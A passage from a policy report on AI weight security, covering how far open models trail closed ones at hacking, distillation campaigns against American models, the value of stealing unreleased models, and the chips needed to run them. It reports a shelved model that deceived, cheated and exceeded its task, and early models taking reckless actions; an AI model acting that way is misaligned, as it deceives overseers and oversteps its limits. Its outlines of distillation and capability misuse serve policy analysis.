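| AISI's simulated network attack | More than 7 months |
| CAISI's broad set of tests, some of them private | About 8 months |

The second row comes from the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, which quotes the paper. So DeepSeek described its model more modestly than its own benchmark results would suggest.

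Some public tests have become too easy to separate the leading models. On three sets of competition mathematics, V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78%. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which V4 Pro did badly. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

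This evidence doesn't support applying a fixed correction to open models' general lag to estimate their lag at hacking. Epoch's figures show a lag of six to seven months at hacking and four months in general, but their dates are almost five months apart and they involve different open models. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show a smaller lag at hacking than overall. The model's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026, so it was four months behind at hacking and six months behind overall.

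The difference in lag between short and long tasks has better support, though AISI considers its network tests the weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's short tasks and nearly seven months behind on the long attack, where it matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked a particular hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

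A gap between two models should widen on long tasks because the chances of error add up over many steps. If an attack has 32 steps and a model must get every one right, a model that succeeds 99% of the time at each step completes the attack 72% of the time, while one that succeeds 95% of the time completes it only 19% of the time. The two would score almost the same on a test of single steps. Real models can go back and correct mistakes, which shrinks the effect, but a thief who wants to automate whole attacks should still gain more from a stolen model than short tests would suggest.

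The lag also depends on which date counts as the release. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October and published the weights 11 days later. Measuring to the announcement would cut Raschka's lag from 64 days to 53, but attackers did not yet have a free substitute for a stolen model during those 11 days. For a weight-security mandate, the lag should be measured to the day people can download the weights.

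It is harder to establish how well test scores predict real attacks. AISI's original networks have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that completes one might fail against a well-run company. Low scores could also lead people to underestimate a model. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment with Firefox security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. The open model GLM-5.3 turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks would have required only one click from a victim. A model can trail the best closed ones by half a year and still be able to break into software that hundreds of millions of people use.

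A legislator can infer only so much from a lag, because it measures how long ago a closed model had the same ability, while the harm *h* depends on what the better model can do that the open one can't. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general index, but a few days before its weights came out, it failed to take control of any target in a test where the best closed models took control of about half. A three-month lag can mean a very large difference in ability if closed models have just jumped ahead, and a small one if they haven't.

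The government tests suit the question of theft well in one respect, because CAISI and AISI ran the American models with their outer safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, switched off. A thief who had the weights would not face those safeguards either. Tests of the public versions would have understated what stolen copies of the closed models could do.

### What it costs to run them

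Open models are often much cheaper to use. According to AISI, a full run at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at the developers' advertised prices. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, AISI found that Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4 Pro $0.28. AISI ran the open models on other companies' servers, so actual costs may differ.

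These prices could shorten the lag in practice. AISI gave each model the same number of tokens, but an attacker is limited by money, and one Opus run costs as much as about 70 runs with V4 Pro. Repeated attempts help most when a model succeeds occasionally. If Kimi K3 has a one in ten chance of completing The Last Ones and each attempt is independent, ten attempts give it a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts help much less when a model keeps stalling at the same step, and on a real network the failures might alert the defenders.

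The price difference matters less than it appears to, partly because closed developers also sell small, cheap models. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, a closed model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Also, someone who stole Claude would pay only for computing power rather than Anthropic's prices, as with an open model. Advertised prices therefore help explain why a paying criminal might switch to an open model, but they are a poor guide to the value of a stolen model.

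### Which lag to use for which danger

A general index is convenient, but few of the dangers that a mandate is meant to prevent depend on general ability. The following are the most suitable figures available in December 2026:

| Danger | Most suitable lag | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals attacking single software flaws | 4 to 7 months, from AISI's short tasks and Epoch's hacking index | Says little about how much more the better model can do |
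| Automated attacks on whole networks | 5 to 7 months, from AISI's simulated networks | Few networks, most of them weakly defended |
| A rival developer using a stolen model | 6 to 8 months, from CAISI's general tests | Does not measure skill at AI research |
| A foreign state using a stolen model | No public figure | The state's own best model may be secret |
| Biological weapons | No public figure | Existing tests measure willingness to answer, not accuracy |

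For hacking, a legislator should use the longer end of the range if the main worry is automated attacks, and the shorter end if the main worry is models helping people who already know how to hack. Raschka's 93 days is too short for either purpose. It comes from a general index, and hacking-specific tests show longer lags for models of the same period, including five months for Kimi K3.1 Pro itself.

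For rival developers, CAISI's figures are a better guide than Epoch's four months. A developer that stole a model would want it for difficult new work, and private tests are closer to that than public benchmarks, which other developers may have trained for. CAISI's figures are still only a rough substitute for a measure of the lag in AI research skill, which nobody appears to have published. None of these figures include the internal lead, which is the time a company keeps a model to itself before release.

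Lags also differ among skills largely unrelated to these dangers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a September 2026 test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, in which open models trailed by about seven months. The same list includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for a home computer match the best models within a year or less. That longer wait matters for an attacker who can't or won't rent a server, but it does little to strengthen the case for a mandate, because such a person could not run a stolen frontier model at home either.

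The lack of a measurement matters most in biology. GLM-5.2 answered CAISI's sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. CAISI did not check whether the answers were right, so the results describe the model's safeguards and not its knowledge. A detailed answer containing a mistake could set a would-be attacker back.

General science tests are no substitute for testing how well a model can help a novice work out why an experiment failed. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. These scores are weak evidence that the lag has disappeared, because the best models are all close to the top of the scale and choosing an answer from a list is very different from helping a novice troubleshoot. The lag in that kind of help could also be much longer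 than the general lag if open developers filter their training data.

A proper measurement would follow the same steps as the hacking tests. Evaluators would remove the refusals from an open model and a series of older closed ones, give them all the same practical laboratory problems, and have specialists grade the answers for accuracy. They would then look for the first closed model that did as well as the open one. Governments may have done this privately, and would have good reasons not to publish the details. Without a figure, a legislator who wants a mandate mainly to prevent biological attacks should estimate its benefit for a lag of a few months and for a lag of several years, and check whether the law is worthwhile in both cases.

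## How rivals catch up without stealing weights

Open models are only months behind closed ones, although there is no public record of an outsider stealing a leading closed model's weights. Unless thefts have gone unnoticed, rival developers are catching up in ways that a weight-security mandate doesn't block. They train on closed models' answers, read published research, hire people from the leading companies and make their own discoveries.

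### Learning from another model's answers

To distill a model, known as the teacher, a developer sends it a large number of questions and stores the answers. Training then adjusts the weights of the developer's own model, the student, so that it becomes likely to write the same answers. If the question is *x* and the teacher's answer consists of the tokens *y1*, *y2* and so on, training makes this sum as small as possible:

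L = −Σ log p(yt | x, y1, …, yt−1)

Here *p* is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next token. The better the student predicts the teacher, the smaller the sum. Developers train on ordinary text in the same way, but a strong model's answers can show every step of a solution, which text from the web seldom does.

Developers can also use the teacher model in reinforcement learning, in which a student model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes rivals using Claude to invent tasks and grade another model's work. It also acknowledges that AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

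Distillation, which trains a student model on another model's answers, can transfer a lot of ability if the student is large enough. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) discusses several Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on answers from its R1 model. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. About 4 billion tokens of answers are enough to distill R1, and Epoch thinks the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

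Even a developer that met RAND's SL5 would be exposed to distillation. It could keep its weights on an isolated network, but it would still have to send answers to its customers, and a distiller needs only those answers. Stopping distillation means finding suspicious patterns among paying customers, which has little to do with protecting the weights. A single request for help with data analysis looks harmless, but Anthropic becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

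### The allegations and the replies

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. So a distiller can keep up with a developer's releases, much as a spy with lasting access to the developer's network could.

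OpenAI made a similar accusation, telling a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to get around its access restrictions and collect its models' answers, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of using about 29 million more exchanges to distill Claude, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*.

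The US government accused six firms of large-scale distillation in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) calls distillation "the core" of the firms' strategy. The agencies think the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns but do not allege that it directed them. They also dispute DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for its training cost, which they say leaves out the cost of distilled data.

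A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and none of the six firms responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The figures come from the companies that say they were victims. Nobody has independently verified them, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* by SCSP, a Washington think tank that wants stronger action.

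The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a firm gained. In Anthropic's February figures, MiniMax had almost four times as many exchanges with Claude as Moonshot, yet Moonshot now makes the best open model. Moonshot may have made better use of the answers, taken more from other American models, or relied less on distillation.

### Published research, hired staff and independent training

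Techniques spread quickly even when a company publishes few details, because competitors who know that something works have a better idea of where to look. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers built their own within months, some with far less computing power. Epoch also cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding model, within seven months of its release.

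Employees also take know-how with them when they change companies, though hiring probably helps American developers at least as much as Chinese ones. Epoch estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Published research also helps both sides. When DeepSeek publishes a better training method, American companies can use it on far more chips than DeepSeek has.

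Chinese developers also learn from each other. People quoted in AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* say that DeepSeek supplies a strong base model, which other Chinese companies train further. This is hearsay, and it is probably too simple because Z.ai has been developing its own GLM models since 2021.

Nathan Lambert thinks independent work explains most of Z.ai's success. In *GLM-5.3*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, he notes that the company built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and improved it through much more reinforcement learning. A developer can't get the software and computing power for this by copying another model's answers, but it can buy some of the training tasks, and Lambert reports that American data companies are selling them to Chinese developers.

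He thinks release schedules matter even more. Z.ai probably publishes a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. Z.ai can use those months to improve its model, so the lag between their public releases is shorter than the real gap between the companies.

### How much of the catch-up comes from distillation

The agencies' description of distillation as "core" is hard to reconcile with Lambert's view that it is not the major factor. Benchmark scores can't settle the disagreement because they don't show how developers achieved them.

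Epoch's estimate falls between them. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch, guesses that distillation lets a developer match a model's general abilities with several times less computing power, which would offset much, but not all, of a tenfold disadvantage. He calls the evidence patchy. Some of it measures savings in data and some in model size, and neither converts neatly into computing power.

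DeepSeek's researchers estimated in October that their lag of roughly three to six months could grow to nine if they lost all access to distillation, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). By that estimate, distillation saves DeepSeek three to six months. The estimate is second-hand, but the researchers made it for internal use and had little reason to exaggerate their dependence on American models. If they are right, distillation matters a great deal, but a company without it would still be less than a year behind.

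This evidence fits fairly well with Amodei's claim that distillation can bring China's best models within a few months of American ones but not past them. He argues in his July statement for Anthropic that developers need enormous computing power to build the strongest models, and that distillation only partly makes up for a shortage of chips. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, but Epoch reaches a similar conclusion. The claim is weaker as a long-run prediction, because a developer that gets close by copying answers could then take the lead with one good idea of its own.

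### What a mandate can still prevent

If these routes determine how quickly open models catch up, a mandate will do little to slow those models down. In the earlier formula, the routes determine *T*, while a mandate changes only the chance of theft. Even if a law made theft impossible, the next open model would arrive about as soon as before, unless undetected thefts are already helping its developer.

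The mandate can still stop a thief from closing the gap overnight, since someone who steals the weights gets the whole model immediately. Epoch points out that without the weights, even a rival who instantly understood all the new techniques would need perhaps three months to train a model with them. A distiller also has to collect the original model's answers and train on them, and the result is often narrower than the original. For example, OpenAI's distilled "mini" models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge.

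### Action against distillation

The companies' defences seem to be having some effect. According to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai missed its November 2026 target for releasing its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved. This is evidence against Lambert's view, though it comes from one person. Z.ai meanwhile released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says performs as well as models three or four times its size.

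But when Anthropic banned fraudulent accounts, distillers replaced them within hours, according to Just Security. Developers can also buy records of other people's conversations with American models. According to Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, this is much harder to stop than direct requests. The US agencies suggest secretly giving suspected distillers slightly altered answers. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it.

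Government action has been slower. In an April memo, the White House accused groups, mainly Chinese ones, of distilling American models on an industrial scale (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)), but Lawfare doubted that the plan behind the memo would deter anyone. As of June, export controls did not cover large-scale unauthorised distillation, according to Osmonbekov's (2026) *Fortune* article on the Alibaba dispute.

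Just Security proposes escalating penalties. The Commerce Department would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named on it. If they carried on, the president would bar American cloud companies from renting them computing power for training, and finally block their property and dealings under US jurisdiction. Z.ai's record suggests that the first stage would not be enough. The department listed the company in January 2025, and the agencies accuse it of taking billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. But tougher penalties could provoke China, which has threatened countermeasures and could restrict exports of critical minerals.

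### Money

In May 2026 Lambert predicted that Chinese open-weight developers would have trouble getting funding before others, possibly by the end of the year. He expected this to affect their models three to nine months later (Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026)). If the trouble started in December, the lag would begin to grow between March and September 2027. But by August Lambert had reported that Z.ai had reached $1 billion in annual revenue, so the prediction may not apply to every company.

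He also expects closed developers to benefit from having more users. People who use AI agents at work supply realistic tasks and feedback that a company can train on. A developer that releases its weights sees much less of how people use them.

### Decisions to withhold weights

A company can lengthen the lag by not publishing its weights. In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but planned to hold back the weights for about two weeks so that selected security partners could first test the model, because of its hacking ability. It promised to publish the weights once its safety evaluations were finished, and they were out by October. Two weeks add little to a lag of several months, but the company had made publication depend on the results of its tests.

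According to Webster (2026) in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Alibaba kept the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 closed and offered it only through its own service, probably for business reasons. Unlike the start-ups, Alibaba has a large cloud business that it wants customers to use. It went back to publishing its top models with Qwen 3.8 and asked companies that host them for a share of the revenue.

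Beijing could stop open releases altogether but has good reasons not to. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, argues that wide adoption helps Chinese developers improve their models, which leads to more adoption. By March, people had built more than 100,000 models on Qwen. Webster adds that open release attracts investors and staff and lets companies reach users they have too few chips to serve.

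He expects officials to intervene only if they see a security risk that they can't reduce and that outweighs these benefits. He doubts that fear of dissidents will prompt them to act, since the state already monitors online life closely and the best models need expensive hardware. A major cyberattack or a demonstration that a model could help create a pathogen seems more likely to do so. Even then, Beijing might require safeguards rather than impose a ban. Officials may also feel they have time, because American developers will probably encounter new dangers first.

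Webster asked in August whether Beijing would accept an open model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. In November Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI found comparable to Mythos 5 at hacking, so for now Beijing appears to accept such a model.

A ban would make criminals wait longer for a free substitute, but the Chinese state could still use its companies' unpublished models. The extra wait might be short, because published weights would remain available and the best American open model trails the best Chinese one by only about three months. Criminals could also try to steal the newly closed Chinese models, which an American mandate would not protect.

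### The nine-month forecast

At the end of November, Ahmed (2026) of *Tom's Hardware* estimated in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months. Ahmed attributes this to export controls, Chinese chip technology that is still maturing, and the crackdown on distillation. The DeepSeek researchers also estimated nine months, but they assumed a complete loss of access to distillation. Distillers keep finding new routes, so nine months is better read as a high estimate of the lag the crackdown alone could cause, though tighter chip controls could add to it.

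tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, single out distillation among the ways in which Chinese developers draw on American work because it may matter a lot and is comparatively easy to fix. Success would also make weight security more valuable. In the earlier example with no lasting harm, lengthening the lag from six months to nine raises a mandate's value from $1.5 billion to $2.4 billion. Those figures assume that the risk of theft stays the same, but a rival that can no longer learn from a model's answers has more reason to steal its weights.

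## Protecting models that have not been released

Epoch, CAISI and AISI all count the lag from the day a closed model is released, but a thief inside the developer's network can steal the model earlier. The developer usually has the model for weeks or months before release, and this internal lead adds to the time for which a stolen copy is better than anything people can download.

In the earlier example, the lag was four months and the thief struck one month after release, so the lead was three months and the mandate was worth $0.9 billion. Now suppose the company keeps the finished model internal for three months and the thief strikes one month after it is finished. The theft then occurs two months before release, so *a* is −2, the thief's lead is six months, and the benefit is 0.15 × $2 billion × 6, or $1.8 billion. With a 12-month lag, the same internal lead raises the benefit from $3.3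 billion to $4.2 billion. Internal lead therefore makes a larger proportional difference when the public gap is narrow. Even if an open model matched the closed one on the day the closed one was released, preventing a theft two months earlier would still be worth $0.6 billion.

This calculation adds internal lead to a fixed public lag, but a longer internal lead can shorten the public lag. If open developers rely on their own research, a company that delays a release by three months doesn't delay them, so the internal lead grows by three months, the public lag shrinks by the same amount, and the total stays the same. If they rely on distillation, the delay holds them up too, because they can't collect a model's answers before they have access to it. Open developers seem to do some of each, so each extra month of internal lead probably adds less than a month to the total.

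### How long companies keep models to themselves

The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the company first spent 24 hours checking that an early version was unlikely to damage its own systems, which it had never done before. Staff began using that version on 24 February 2026, and selected partners received the model on 7 April. Anthropic decided against a general release largely because the model could independently find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers.

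The public got a model of this class on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, according to mythos.one, an unofficial site about the Mythos models. The internal lead was therefore 105 days, or about three and a half months. This slightly overstates the lead if the unfinished February version was much weaker than the final one. On the illustrative figures, a lead of that length is worth about $1 billion.

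Mythos 5 came out in June. About five months later, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI found comparable to Mythos 5 at hacking. Someone who had stolen Mythos Preview in February could have been ahead of open models for up to eight months. The lead may have been shorter, because an open model could have matched the older Mythos Preview before one matched Mythos 5.

Even after a model is released, the public may not be able to use all of its abilities. Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of the same model. Fable 5 passes high-risk requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 drops some of these safeguards for trusted partners. A thief who took the weights in July would presumably have gained hacking abilities that ordinary customers could not use.

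Other cases with known dates suggest that developers have models internally several months before releasing them. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Epoch AI lists December 2024 as the first publication date of OpenAI's o3 and April 2025 as its release date.

| Model | Existed by | Reached the public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months |
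| o3 | 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | Almost 4 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 9 June 2026, through Fable 5 | 3.5 months |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | Never | No end date |

These gaps are only roughly comparable because they start from different events (the end of training, an announcement and the first internal use). Companies also tend to publish such dates when something unusual has happened. Three months is still a reasonable figure for an example.

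GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a model can stay inside a company indefinitely. OpenAI planned to release it in October 2026 but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company had found high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), people had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. Unless OpenAI deletes the weights, they remain worth stealing until an open model is as good. The faults that stopped the release would also be a problem for a thief, though probably a smaller one if the thief wanted to use the model for hacking.

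Delaney and Acharya (2025) point out in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that had reached gold-medal standard at the leading international mathematics competition, which it did not plan to release for months. Anthropic also had unreleased models in autumn 2026 that scored above its public ones, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He argues that an outsider who saw only the public models could mistake the company's faster progress for a single jump at Mythos.

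Faster progress makes a given internal lead more valuable. If a company's models improve twice as fast as before, a three-month lead represents as much improvement as a six-month lead used to. *h* therefore rises even if the lead in months stays the same, because the stolen model is further ahead of whatever the thief would otherwise use.

It isn't obvious whether models are easier to steal before or after release. Fewer data centres hold an unreleased model, but developers frequently modify it, as Delaney and Acharya note, and staff need access to do that. Outsiders have gained access to unreleased models by accident. In July 2025, a staff member at the US Department of Government Efficiency leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Such access lets someone send requests to a model but doesn't give them its weights.

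### Models that do AI research

Stealing a chatbot saves a rival the cost of building a similar one, but stealing a model that is good at AI research could also help the rival improve every model it builds afterwards. Delaney and Acharya therefore expect companies to keep such models to themselves for longer, since selling access would give competitors the same help. They also think a state that wants to lead in AI, rather than follow closely, would have to steal models before their release.

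Suppose a model makes its user's research progress *s* times as fast, and a thief has it for *m* months before an equally good open model appears. The thief gains

(s − 1) × m

months of ordinary progress. If *s* is 1.7 and *m* is six months, the gain is about four months. The thief keeps this gain after the open model arrives, because its own models have already improved, so the gain belongs in *K*. If the thief was also the leading open-weight developer, four extra months of progress might be enough to erase the four-month lag that Epoch measured.

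The most detailed evidence on *s* comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and the use of AI. METR took no payment for the work.

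METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on an index of general ability had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Taken literally, that means AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, the figure used for *s* above.

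Unreleased models seem to have become more valuable to steal during 2026. In April, Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's unusually large gains to factors other than AI doing research, though it was less confident in its conclusion than for any earlier model. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

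### What a thief would get out of it

METR measured how much Anthropic's staff gain from using the company's models on its own computers, not how much a rival would gain from the weights alone. There are several reasons to expect the rival's gain to be smaller.

One is that the rival already has AI models to help with its research. It can use the best open model, its own unreleased models and, if it gets around the restrictions, the public version of Claude. The *s* in the formula should measure only the improvement over these. If a rival already progresses 1.4 times as fast with open models and a stolen model would raise this to 1.7, *s* is 1.7 ÷ 1.4, or about 1.2. Six months with the stolen model would then gain the rival little more than one month.

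The rival also needs computing power. In Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, METR's Ajeya Cotra uses a simple model in which research labour *L* and computing power for experiments *C* matter equally. The rate at which researchers find better training methods is then proportional to

√(L × C)

A model that does the work of many researchers raises *L* but leaves *C* unchanged. If *L* rises tenfold, which is roughly what Cotra thinks Anthropic has achieved, new methods arrive about 3.2 times as fast. Overall progress speeds up by less, because it also depends on the computing power available for training. A rival with fewer chips could run fewer copies of the stolen model, and the chips running them would be unavailable for experiments. If it could only triple *L*, new methods would arrive at most 1.7 times as fast.

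The gain in labour is itself uncertain. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), also of METR, calculates from this that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output. He assumes that the new code is as good as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

A thief would also lack the software through which Anthropic's staff use the model, the private code it works on, and the staff's experience with its mistakes. Early internal versions of Mythos Preview took some reckless actions, which Anthropic could study and try to correct. The speed-up may differ even among companies with excellent staff. *My picture of the present in AI* gives one observer's guess that Anthropic benefits more than OpenAI and much more than Google DeepMind, partly because its internal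 models are better.

These obstacles are serious for a criminal gang but much less so for a company like DeepSeek or Moonshot, which already runs very large models and has its own research code. According to the same essay, much of AI research also consists of small, fairly self-contained experiments, so a model can be useful without information about all of a company's software. A thief might also get a version of the model that customers never have. During training, Anthropic keeps a "helpful only" version of its models, without safeguards, for testing. Someone who stole that version would not have to retrain it to stop it refusing dangerous requests.

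A stolen copy also becomes outdated. If Anthropic now makes two years of its former progress in one, a copy taken today will be as far behind the company's best model in six months as a copy used to be after a year. A single theft would then be a much weaker way to overtake Anthropic. But a criminal only needs to be ahead of the people defending a particular network, and to a criminal the copy loses value as fast as open models improve. A rival can still use the copy to speed up its research before the copy is out of date.

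Someone who can reach an unreleased model's weights might also tamper with them. Delaney and Acharya worry that a saboteur could corrupt a model that helps train its successors, passing the fault on to them. Security measures against theft also help against sabotage, and that benefit doesn't depend on how good open models are.

### Weights and research methods

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently thinks facts about how it does research would help its competitors even without the weights. It may also have had commercial reasons to redact more than it needed to.

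In Cotra's account of progress, a model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If a stolen method triples efficiency, a rival can get as much from a $100 million training run as it previously would have from a $300 million one, and it can use the method again for its next model. Stolen weights give the rival only one model, but it gets that model immediately and without any training.

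Whether a model's weights or its training methods are more valuable to steal depends on the thief. Criminals and terrorists can't afford to train a leading model, so they have little use for anything but the weights. A rival with plenty of chips might well prefer the methods, at least while people still do much of the research. As models take over more of that work, the weights become more valuable to the rival too, because a good enough model could rediscover many of the methods.

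Methods are harder to protect than weights. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design their models, according to Delaney and Acharya, whereas no outsider is publicly known to have stolen a leading closed model's weights. Some of the best defences for weights do not protect methods. The limit of one megabyte per second that makes copying a terabyte of weights take days would let out a one-megabyte document describing a new training method in a second. Broader measures such as vetting staff and securing the network help protect both. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked hardware that protects weights, code and data in use as the fourth most important priority in AI security, and a tamper-proof module for weights alone as the eighth.

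Neither the EU Code nor California's SB 53 appears to require companies to protect their research methods. Commitment 6 of the Code, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers the protection of models, and SB 53 requires developers to describe how they secure weights. Leaving out research methods is sensible if the aim is to keep dangerous models away from criminals, but it is a significant gap if the aim is to stop a rival country's developers from catching up. However, a law against leaks of know-how would have to restrict what researchers can say to each other and where they can work next.

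### How the EU Code and SB 53 reach unreleased models

Both sets of rules apply to weights before release, but in different ways. The Code's duty to protect a model applies whether or not the developer ever sells it. OpenAI has signed the Code, so under this wording it must keep protecting GPT-6.1 Astra until it deletes or publishes the weights, or until a more capable open model is available.

The Code is weaker on supervision. A developer must send the AI Office its report on a model before placing that model on the market, so a model used only internally may never require a report. The AI Office would still have the developer's general security framework, but it might not know that a more capable model existed. The AI Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, which could weaken the Commission's position in a dispute over a model that is never released.

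SB 53 explicitly mentions unreleased weights, so a company can't leave them out of its published framework just because they aren't yet part of a product. But the framework describes the company's general practice and doesn't have to reveal which models the company has. A company could also describe the same modest protection for a model that does AI research as for one that answers customers' emails.

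Delaney and Acharya want the US government to require companies to report more about their most capable internal models, including how they use and protect them. They also suggest that CAISI, which currently tests some models shortly before release, start testing earlier. A regulator can't judge whether a company's security is adequate without knowing roughly how capable its best internal model is. The reports would be worth stealing too, so the government would have to guard them about as carefully as the companies guard the models.

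## Chip export controls and weight security together

Stolen weights are no use without chips to run them. A thief needs anything from about a dozen chips to tens of thousands, depending on how they plan to use the model, so US limits on China's chip supply most affect thieves who plan to use it at large scale.

### Running one copy

Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and all of them have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. At 4 bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, about the combined memory of ten Nvidia H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes each. But the actual file is 1.56 terabytes, and the chips also need working memory for each conversation, so ten are not enough. H200s usually come in servers of eight, so in practice someone would use two servers, or 16 chips.

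GMI Cloud, which rents out chips, charges $2.60 an hour for an H200, so sixteen cost about $42 an hour, or $1,000 a day. Newer chips are better value. Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero* (2026), an account by a self-funded hosting company, describes running the model on one server with eight Nvidia B300 chips. The server handled 16 sessions at once, each producing at least 32 tokens a second. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* (2026) gives a retail price of $3 per chip-hour, so the server costs $24 an hour, or about $17,000 a month, which many criminal groups could afford.

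Thieves would also need some skill to run a stolen model. Umans had K3 running on the day the weights came out, without help from Moonshot, but it relied on public software that supported the model from the start. Nobody publishes such software for a closed model, so thieves would have to write it or steal it too.

### Running 100,000 agents

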